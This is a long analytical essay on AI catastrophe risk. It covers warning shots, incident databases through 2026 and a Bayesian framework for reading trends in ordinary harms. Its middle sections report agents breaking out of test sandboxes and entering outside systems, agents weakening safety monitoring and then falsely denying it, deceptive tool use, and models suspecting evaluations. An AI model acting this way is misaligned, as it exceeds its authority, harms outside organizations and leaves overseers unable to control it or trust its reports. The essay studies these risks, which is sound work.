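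Very realistic tests would also make real use less of a first attempt, provided the system couldn't distinguish the two. Monitoring and backup defences would make that attempt less critical, because people could stop a failure before it spread. Yudkowsky would answer that Viking 1's radio link was a safeguard of this kind. Once something went wrong with the link itself, no one could repair the lander. The example is a reason to have several independent safeguards, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

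Researchers could partly test whether fixes carry over between models by fixing a fault in one model, predicting whether the same fix will work in the next, and checking the result. Repeated success would be evidence for Christiano and Marks, while repeated failure between models that were safe to study would be a reason not to trust such predictions for a dangerous one. Even after repeated success, predicting what would work in a system that could overpower humanity would require extrapolation, and the earlier results would be a good guide only if the step to that system resembled the earlier steps.

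### Warning shots

A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger. For example, developers might catch an AI system trying to take control, then study how it happened. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that such warnings may come, but they doubt that people would use them well.

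A warning may not look very serious. AI systems have already tried to deceive people or escape from their servers, but mostly in a small share of trials and under artificial conditions, so the results were easy to dismiss. They also write that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so danger may not increase in proportion to ability.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to leave humanity no chance to recover, so any warning shot would have to come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the danger came from bad people, and that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might conclude that the AI should have been smart enough to notice.

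Even a clear warning may not lead to action. COVID made the world pay attention to pandemics, and scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak caused it. Yet according to Yudkowsky and Soares, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing with little restriction in August 2025. One case is weak evidence of how people respond to disasters, and the nuclear industry did make large changes after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But those accidents exposed dangers in reactors already in operation, while an AI warning shot would have to convince people of dangers in a system that did not yet exist.

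Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could find the cause of an AI failure. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. They also found that the controls for releasing the cabin pressure were behind the fire, so nobody could open the hatch in time. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon did so.

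AI developers usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after people had linked it to cases of psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can analyse such a failure in detail, because developers train AI systems instead of designing each part.

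Developers may be able to explain some of a model's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers can examine the inside of a model, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about such research. But making a behaviour rarer is a poor substitute for explaining it. An engineer who reduced a valve's leak without learning the cause would have little idea whether the valve would hold on a longer flight.

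A good diagnosis may also come too late or lead to the wrong fix. The FAA's quick warning to crews after the Lion Air crash, for example, did not prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash.

This is a strong argument for deciding in advance how to respond to a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They want governments to be equally ready to stop the development of superintelligence if a smaller disaster gives them the chance.

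Governments that reject that goal could still prepare by deciding which records AI companies must keep, who will investigate a serious failure, and what findings would stop a company from using a model or training a stronger one. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI, but they want governments to monitor AI failures and get better at handling surprises. Regulators could keep the 737 MAX grounded while they examined it, but AI developers might have only a few months before a competitor released a more capable system. That would leave little time to set up an investigation after a warning.

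## The record of AI incidents to December 2026

Nearly all AI accidents on record have been survivable. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, an open archive of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide which ones qualify. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives 149 incidents for 2023. The *Responsible AI* chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field gives 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4 percent (Stanford HAI, 2025), and 362 for 2025, an increase of about 55 percent (Stanford HAI, 2026).

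### What the databases count

There is no full-year count for 2026 yet, but the database gives its entries sequential IDs, which show how fast editors are adding them.

| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to 21 September 2026 | at least 79 |

The first and third rows come from the quarterly summaries in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and the second follows by subtraction. The last row comes from the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. From February to 21 September, editors added at least 336 entries, well above the total for all of 2024.

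Of the first 122 entries added between May and July, 47 describe events from before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. The batch also includes a cluster from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Totals for past years also change. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 entries for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford's figure.

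Other trackers produce very different numbers. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to search the news in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the British government's AI Security Institute, looks for AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) also reports more than 300 for July. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November.

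The trackers disagree partly because they define an incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. There is also no agreed rule for counting a fault that recurs, or one model's error that hurts many people at once. Established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI.

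### Why a count is not a rate

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compare incident databases to the records health agencies keep of a disease. A rise in reported cases could mean that more people are getting sick, that more people live in the area, or that doctors are testing more. For AI, the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harmful events per use × share of harmful events reported

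The databases record only the number of reports, which grew by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025. If AI use grew tenfold over the same period, harm per use could still have risen or fallen by almost any amount, depending on how reporting changed.

| Share of harmful events reported | Implied change in harmful events per use |
|---|---|
| Doubled | Down 88% |
| Stayed the same | Down 76% |
| Fell by half | Down 51% |
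| Fell to a tenth | Up 143% |

The share of AI incidents that get reported could have risen or fallen since 2023. Journalists pay more attention to AI now, but fabricated legal citations are less newsworthy than they were. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their own failures, which is why Williams and Scurrell consider the published counts severe underestimates.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision, and the state records how many miles the cars drive, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues used these official figures to check what the AI Incident Database alone would have shown. The database had 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, with none in 57 percent of months, and incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days. They concluded that statistical models using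 such data cannot determine the risk by themselves. They recommended that panels of experts use the models to make rougher judgments, such as whether a type of harm is still rare or is spreading quickly.

Most other uses of AI have no equivalent of miles driven. To estimate the use of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues had to count how many programmers had bookmarked eight such programs on GitHub and assume that this interest halved every two years.

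### Use has grown faster than incidents

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers might cover AI, tried to build an AI version of road deaths per mile. They made two indexes and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's figures on reported and removed content
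- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported child-abuse material
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that AI models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts twice.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.77 |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.26 |
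| Incidents relative to use | 100% | 19.6% |

The study has only three yearly data points, for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents grew by an average of roughly 100 percent a year and use by roughly 350 percent. At those rates, the ratio of incidents to use in 2024 would be about 44 percent of its 2023 level.

The direction of the result is fairly robust. Leaving out any one series gives a 2025 ratio between 11 and 31 percent. Trout and colleagues tried 45 ways of leaving out one or two series, and the ratio fell in 44. The exception depended on company data with gaps in 2023.

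The size of the fall is much less certain. Trout and colleagues found a far smaller change when they compared incidents with use at a single company, OpenAI. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. But moderation figures also rise when a company gets better at catching abuse, so they may understate the improvement. The public incident data probably overstate it, because Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported. If the share reported had fallen by four-fifths since 2023, the public data could show the same decline without any improvement in safety.

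Even if the decline is real, it does not show what is happening to the largest losses. Trout and colleagues warn that the ratio does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed, and they think the worst losses are growing. In 2022, a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. These are selected cases, so they can illustrate growth in the worst losses but cannot measure it.

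Incidents per use fell by four-fifths in this study, but use grew so much that the incident index still almost quadrupled. If the chance of a catastrophe per use had fallen just as fast, the chance of one somewhere in the world would have almost quadrupled too.

### Sorting incidents by their causes

Ordinary incidents are relevant to a catastrophe only if they have the same causes. Atherton sorted the 148 entries from May to July 2026 by theme.

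| Type of incident | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual deepfakes and related abuse | 12 |
| Other false media, privacy and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
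| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Government power and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The four groups that consist mainly of fraud, propaganda and fake media make up about half of the entries. The pattern was similar in 2025, when deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 cases that Cybernews reviewed. In a typical deepfake scam, the AI does what a malicious user wants. Better fraud detection by banks would reduce losses from these scams without making AI systems any easier to control.

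Fabricated citations and other wrong answers occur when an AI fails at its task, so more capable models may make fewer of them. But greater capability could also increase the danger of losing control, because a more capable system would be harder to stop if it were pursuing something its developers didn't want.

Only 11 of the 148 entries are in the agents and cybersecurity group, and several of those describe criminals using AI as a tool. In one that comes closer to loss of control, from February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. The damage was minor, but most scenarios in which people lose control of an AI would also involve it ignoring an order to stop.

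### The agent incidents of 2026

Several more serious cases came to light in the second half of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models had gone on to enter another company's systems. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

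The models in Anthropic's cases were taking cybersecurity tests that required breaking into practice systems. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's public models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

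According to TechSpot, Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 old runs. That is about 1 run in 23,500, but it doesn't show how often a model would break into a real system if it could. A model can't make this mistake without internet access, which most of the runs may have lacked. The rate among runs with access would then be higher.

Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security and hired METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate them independently for at least eight weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

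By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government is planning stricter rules for AI, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

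Two later cases involved the monitoring that developers rely on to catch such behaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said on 20 October that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. It has since extended its monitoring to every run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for its most capable models.

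The published cases are a small and possibly unrepresentative selection. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had recorded tens of thousands of agent incidents by late September, most with no known harm in the real world. New laws may not reveal many of them. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in during a test, with no injuries and no attempt at concealment, would probably not qualify.

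These cases are more relevant to a catastrophe than deepfakes are. In each, an AI system went beyond what people had authorized, and some of the systems entered outsiders' computers or interfered with oversight. An AI that took control from humanity would presumably have to do the same things on a much larger scale. But it would also have to keep people from stopping it, and nobody has reported that any of these systems did so.

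Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst with a more reassuring interpretation, who thinks it unclear whether the models are really escaping on their own, since people had told them to hack something. A tester who gives a model a hacking task, removes its safeguards and accidentally connects it to the internet has made several mistakes. Those mistakes explain how the models were able to reach real targets, but not why they continued after seeing evidence that the targets were real.

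Nobody has worked out which further failures would turn one of these incidents into a catastrophe, so analysts can't yet weight AI incidents the way they weight nuclear precursors.

### Is a learning curve visible?

If developers are learning from these failures, newer models should misbehave less often. One of Anthropic's tests shows a large improvement. The company put models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep their actions away from other systems, and deliberately weakened it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

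| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test by the AI Security Institute, in which a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

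A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The measured rate is an average over two kinds of scenario:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is how often it misbehaves in those, and b is how often it misbehaves in the rest. Real use should resemble the second kind, so b is the number that matters most. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, b is as high as the measured 3.1 percent allows:

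| Scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate in the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

Suspicion of being tested could account for the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 92 percent of scenarios and never left the sandbox in those, it would score 3.1 percent even while leaving the sandbox at Mythos 5's rate in the other 8 percent.

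This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence for it. The 96 percent figure comes from a different test, and a model can mention that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they acted more recklessly than would be acceptable in real use. A model that thought its sandbox was fake might likewise see less reason to stay inside it. The 3.1 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low for real use.

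Researchers could compare a model's behaviour in scenarios where it expresses suspicion with its behaviour in scenarios where it doesn't. If it behaved similarly in both, the improvement would be easier to believe. But the comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a model may be suspicious without saying so.

The break-ins themselves give only a hint of learning. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that it most wants a model to recognize that a target is real and stop without prompting, and that only the most recent of its first three cases showed this. Anthropic cautions that the three were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Most of OpenAI's published cases date from May and June, possibly because its agents later improved or because it has not finished investigating what happened afterwards.

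### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not yet shown

A test with 1,000 prompts is unlikely to reveal something that happens once in a million uses, but a popular model may reach a million uses within hours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how likely such rare events are before a model is released. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. The researchers estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, which lets them learn from a prompt even if the model has never answered it badly.

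The method works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers draw a sample of prompts that resembles expected use.
2. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model will show the behaviour they are worried about.
3. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and look only at the highest scores.
4. They plot how rare each of these scores is. By the mathematics of extreme values, the points should lie close to a straight line.
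5. They extend the line to the much larger number of prompts expected in real use.

In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10¹² chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁸ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 12 to 8. If the points follow a straight line, it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

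| Number of prompts | Chance of a dangerous answer from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 215,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,600 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 235 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but could still predict that a million prompts would include one with a substantial chance of causing a failure.

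Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving out dangerous chemical information and choosing actions that would gain a model power. They extrapolated across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events too rare to observe directly, but the largest models receive billions of prompts, so forecasts from small tests would have to extend much further than the experiments did.

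In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how likely small models are to produce a rare output. One searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other extrapolates from the model's internal calculations. Both were more accurate than random sampling, and the search method was more accurate than extrapolation.

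All these methods need a good description of the inputs a model will receive. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to misuse a model will break this assumption, and so will customers who find a new use for it. The software test for the Titan IV rocket failed for a similar reason.

OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use. Its *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Models were less likely to recognize these as tests. The method revealed a new kind of deception in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The method is harder to use with agents,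 because a test would have to recreate the websites, files and accounts that an agent could change.

Forecasters must also choose in advance which behaviour to forecast, as Jones and colleagues did with chemical information. They could apply the method to possible precursors of a catastrophe, such as leaving a sandbox or disabling a monitor, and check their forecasts against what models do in use. They can't do this for a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. A forecast about a known route could also be badly wrong if the model behaved differently once it had a real opportunity.

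## How far a trend in ordinary harms should move an estimate of catastrophe

Most recorded AI harms are scams, wrong answers and other failures that society can absorb. The question of whether a fall in these harms makes a catastrophe less likely resembles an old one about workplace accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio based on accident reports. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none.

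Safety engineers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have taken it to mean that small and large accidents have the same causes. If that is true and the ratio never changes, a factory that halves its small accidents will also halve its serious ones.

### Tests of Heinrich's ratio

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original data are not available. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that the safety writer Fred Manuele noticed that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

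Later research has given mixed results. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that minor and severe accidents had different causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf found consistent causes on British railways. Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio in health care. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, review this work and add a much larger test. They used federal records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The records included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

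| Event at a mine | Odds of a death the next year, per extra event | After allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 1.37 times |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

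Much of the apparent link between minor injuries and deaths came from differences in hours worked. A mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind, so its minor injuries and deaths rise together even if their rates per hour are unrelated. Total days lost gave a similar result. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none, but only 2.7 times the odds after adjusting for hours worked.

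A weak link remained, but it did not follow the order of severity that the triangle implies. Events that hurt nobody predicted deaths slightly better than most injuries did. A likely reason is that about three-quarters of these events were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine, which could easily have killed someone, unlike most accidents that sprain a wrist.

The totals don't form a triangle either, partly because mines have to report only certain kinds of events when nobody is hurt. For each fatal year at a mine, the records contain about 2 disabling injuries, 149 injuries with lost or restricted days, 71 lesser injuries and 33 events without injury. Yorio and Moore got closer to a triangle when they grouped injuries by days lost, but they chose the groups after trying several, which makes the result less convincing.

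They conclude that a mine with fewer small incidents should have fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion. Even that may be too strong, because a badly run mine could have more of both without the small incidents causing the deaths or revealing anything about them. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths at a mine the following year, but it used the same federal databases, so it is not an independent check. The link was at least measurable in mining, whereas incident rates among American airlines in the 1990s were no useful guide to the risk of death.

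### Texas City

At an oil refinery, personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, personal safety was improving while process safety was getting worse.

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. By 1 p.m. the liquid, normally six and a half feet deep, had reached 158 feet, but a badly calibrated instrument showed less than nine feet and falling (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007). Twenty minutes later, liquid burst from a vent stack that had never been connected to a flare to burn it off safely. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people in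 or near work trailers and injuring 180.

The Board's full report, U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), gives several measures of the refinery's safety before the explosion:

| Measure | Record before the explosion |
|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | "Best ever" rate, as managers reported in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Up 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
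| Process-safety tasks closed | Down from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004 |
| Actions closed after process-safety investigations | 33 percent at the end of 2004 |
| Equipment available for use | 79th of 82 American refineries in 2004 |

A safety plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The explosion happened six days after that.

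The unit that exploded also had precursors. In the previous five years, more than three-quarters of the tower's startups had taken the liquid above the range of the level instrument, and operators had not reported it. The vent system had released flammable material at least eight times. BP investigated only two of these releases as safety incidents according to the full report, or three according to the Board's summary.

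The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reached the same conclusion and cited a BP vice president, who said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

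The injury rate may not even have measured injuries well, since some of the improvement could have come from underreporting. Workers said they felt blamed when they got hurt, managers had begun punishing rule-breaking more severely in 2004, and the refinery's own safety plan listed unreported incidents as a major risk.

Hindsight makes the process data look more decisive than they were. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, but only one had an explosion like this. Investigators also knew, after the explosion, which warnings to look for. A fair test would compare many refineries with rising leaks and many without, as Yorio and Moore did for mines. Still, anyone judging in 2004 whether the refinery might explode had much better reason to look at leaks than at minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

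Five years later, on 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The rig had gone seven years without an accident that caused a worker to miss work. Preventing falls and crushed fingers is a different task from controlling the pressure in an oil well, so a crew with an excellent injury record could still make serious errors in controlling the well.

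### A rule for weighing a trend

A trend is evidence about catastrophe only if its probability depends on how high the risk is. At Texas City, managers could have achieved a record low injury rate whether or not the equipment was decaying, because their safety campaigns were about personal behaviour. An increase in leaks, however, was much more likely if the equipment was decaying.

Suppose an executive in 2004 thought there was a 20 percent chance that the refinery was dangerous. If a good injury rate was equally likely in a safe refinery and a dangerous one, it should not have changed that estimate. If a 52 percent rise in leaks was four times as likely in a dangerous refinery as in a safe one, it should have raised the estimate to 50 percent. The fourfold figure is only illustrative.

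For AI, imagine that the world is either high-risk or low-risk, and that nobody knows which. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing a trend:

odds of a high-risk world after the trend = odds before × P(trend | high-risk) / P(trend | low-risk)

The odds are the probability that the world is high-risk divided by the probability that it is low-risk. P(trend | high-risk) is the probability of seeing the trend in a high-risk world. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which alone determines the size of the update. When it equals 1, even a steep trend should leave the odds unchanged.

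### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the world is high-risk, meaning that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. The analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the world is low-risk, meaning that the chance of catastrophe over the same period is 1 percent. The overall estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7 percent.

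Ordinary harms per use then fall by half. If ordinary harms and catastrophes share causes, this should happen more often in a low-risk world, say with probability 0.6 against 0.3. Picture 1,000 possible worlds:

1. Of the 300 high-risk worlds, 90 see harms halve.
2. Of the 700 low-risk worlds, 420 see harms halve.
3. So 90 of the 510 worlds that fit the evidence are high-risk, or about 17.6 percent.
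4. The new estimate is 0.176 × 20% + 0.824 × 1%, or about 4.4 percent.

The answer depends on how ordinary harms are linked to catastrophe. If their causes overlap only slightly, harms are almost as likely to halve in the high-risk world as in the low-risk one, so a halving should barely move the estimate. Dangerous systems may also behave better while they are weak, for instance because they recognize when people are testing them. Harms would then be more likely to halve in the high-risk world, so a halving should raise the estimate.

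| Assumption | Chance that harms halve (high-risk, low-risk) | Estimate if they halve | Chance that harms rise (high-risk, low-risk) | Estimate if they rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | 0.30, 0.60 | 4.4% | 0.45, 0.15 | 11.7% |
| Slight overlap | 0.55, 0.60 | 6.4% | 0.20, 0.15 | 7.9% |
| Dangerous systems behave better while weak | 0.60, 0.50 | 7.5% | 0.15, 0.25 | 4.9% |

In every row, harms also have a 0.25 chance of doing something else, such as staying about the same. That chance is the same in both worlds, so this outcome would leave the estimate at 6.7 percent.

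The halving of ordinary harms would justify halving the risk estimate, to about 3.3 percent, only if that fall were about three times as likely in a low-risk world as in a high-risk one. Cutting the estimate in proportion to harms also fails for larger changes. If harms fell by 90 percent, the estimate would be 0.67 percent, which is lower than the risk in the low-risk world.

A forecaster who would lower the estimate of catastrophe when ordinary harms fall also has to be willing to raise it when they rise. If the two share causes, the possible estimates average exactly 6.7 percent, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Someone who is reassured by falling harms but dismisses rising harms as early problems that will pass is not treating the trend as evidence.

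The starting estimate matters more than the trend in this example. An analyst who began with a 5 percent chance of a high-risk world would lower their estimate of catastrophe from about 2.0 to 1.5 percent after harms halved, even if ordinary harms and catastrophes share causes. One who began at 70 percent would lower it from 14.3 to 11.2 percent, still more than seven times the first analyst's estimate.

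Several years of falling harms are also weaker evidence than they seem. If harms halved five years in a row and each year were independent evidence, the shared-causes estimate would fall to about 1.3 percent. But one cause, such as better content filters, might explain all five declines. Once the analyst knew about the filters, later declines would add little evidence about which world it was.

Doubt about reporting also weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that reporting has changed so much that recorded harms would have a 60 percent chance of halving in either world. The shared-causes estimate would then fall only to 5.1 percent.

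The example leaves out one reason the estimate might fall further. It treats the trend only as evidence about which world we live in, but the work that reduced ordinary harms could also reduce the chance of catastrophe. If it halved that chance in both worlds, the shared-causes estimate would drop to about 2.2 percent, lower than the naive answer. But the analyst would need evidence that the same work prevents catastrophes, and a falling count of ordinary harms doesn't provide it.

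### Choosing the likelihoods

The table's probabilities should depend on which harm is falling. Fabricated legal citations and successful scams could become rarer without AI getting any easier to control, so the slight-overlap row is a reasonable starting point for them.

Incidents in which agents enter systems without permission or ignore orders to stop are closer to the rockfalls in mines. If such behaviour became rare in real use, the shared-causes row would be more plausible, especially if the fix also worked on later, more capable models. A decline seen only in tests would be weaker evidence, because the models might have recognized the tests and behaved differently.

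There is no data yet for the high-risk column. Yorio and Moore could count mines that later had a death, but nobody can count AI catastrophes and look back at the trends that preceded them. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths for a good trend line, and that such a line would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But titotal adds that this estimate would describe today's technology, while people are mostly worried about systems that don't exist yet.

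### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked people which events would change their estimates. Its work began with a tournament in 2022. Hadshar reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

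In April and May 2023, FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and had them look for the sources of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports that the concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

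The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations of danger and were not persuaded by theory, while a no would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point.

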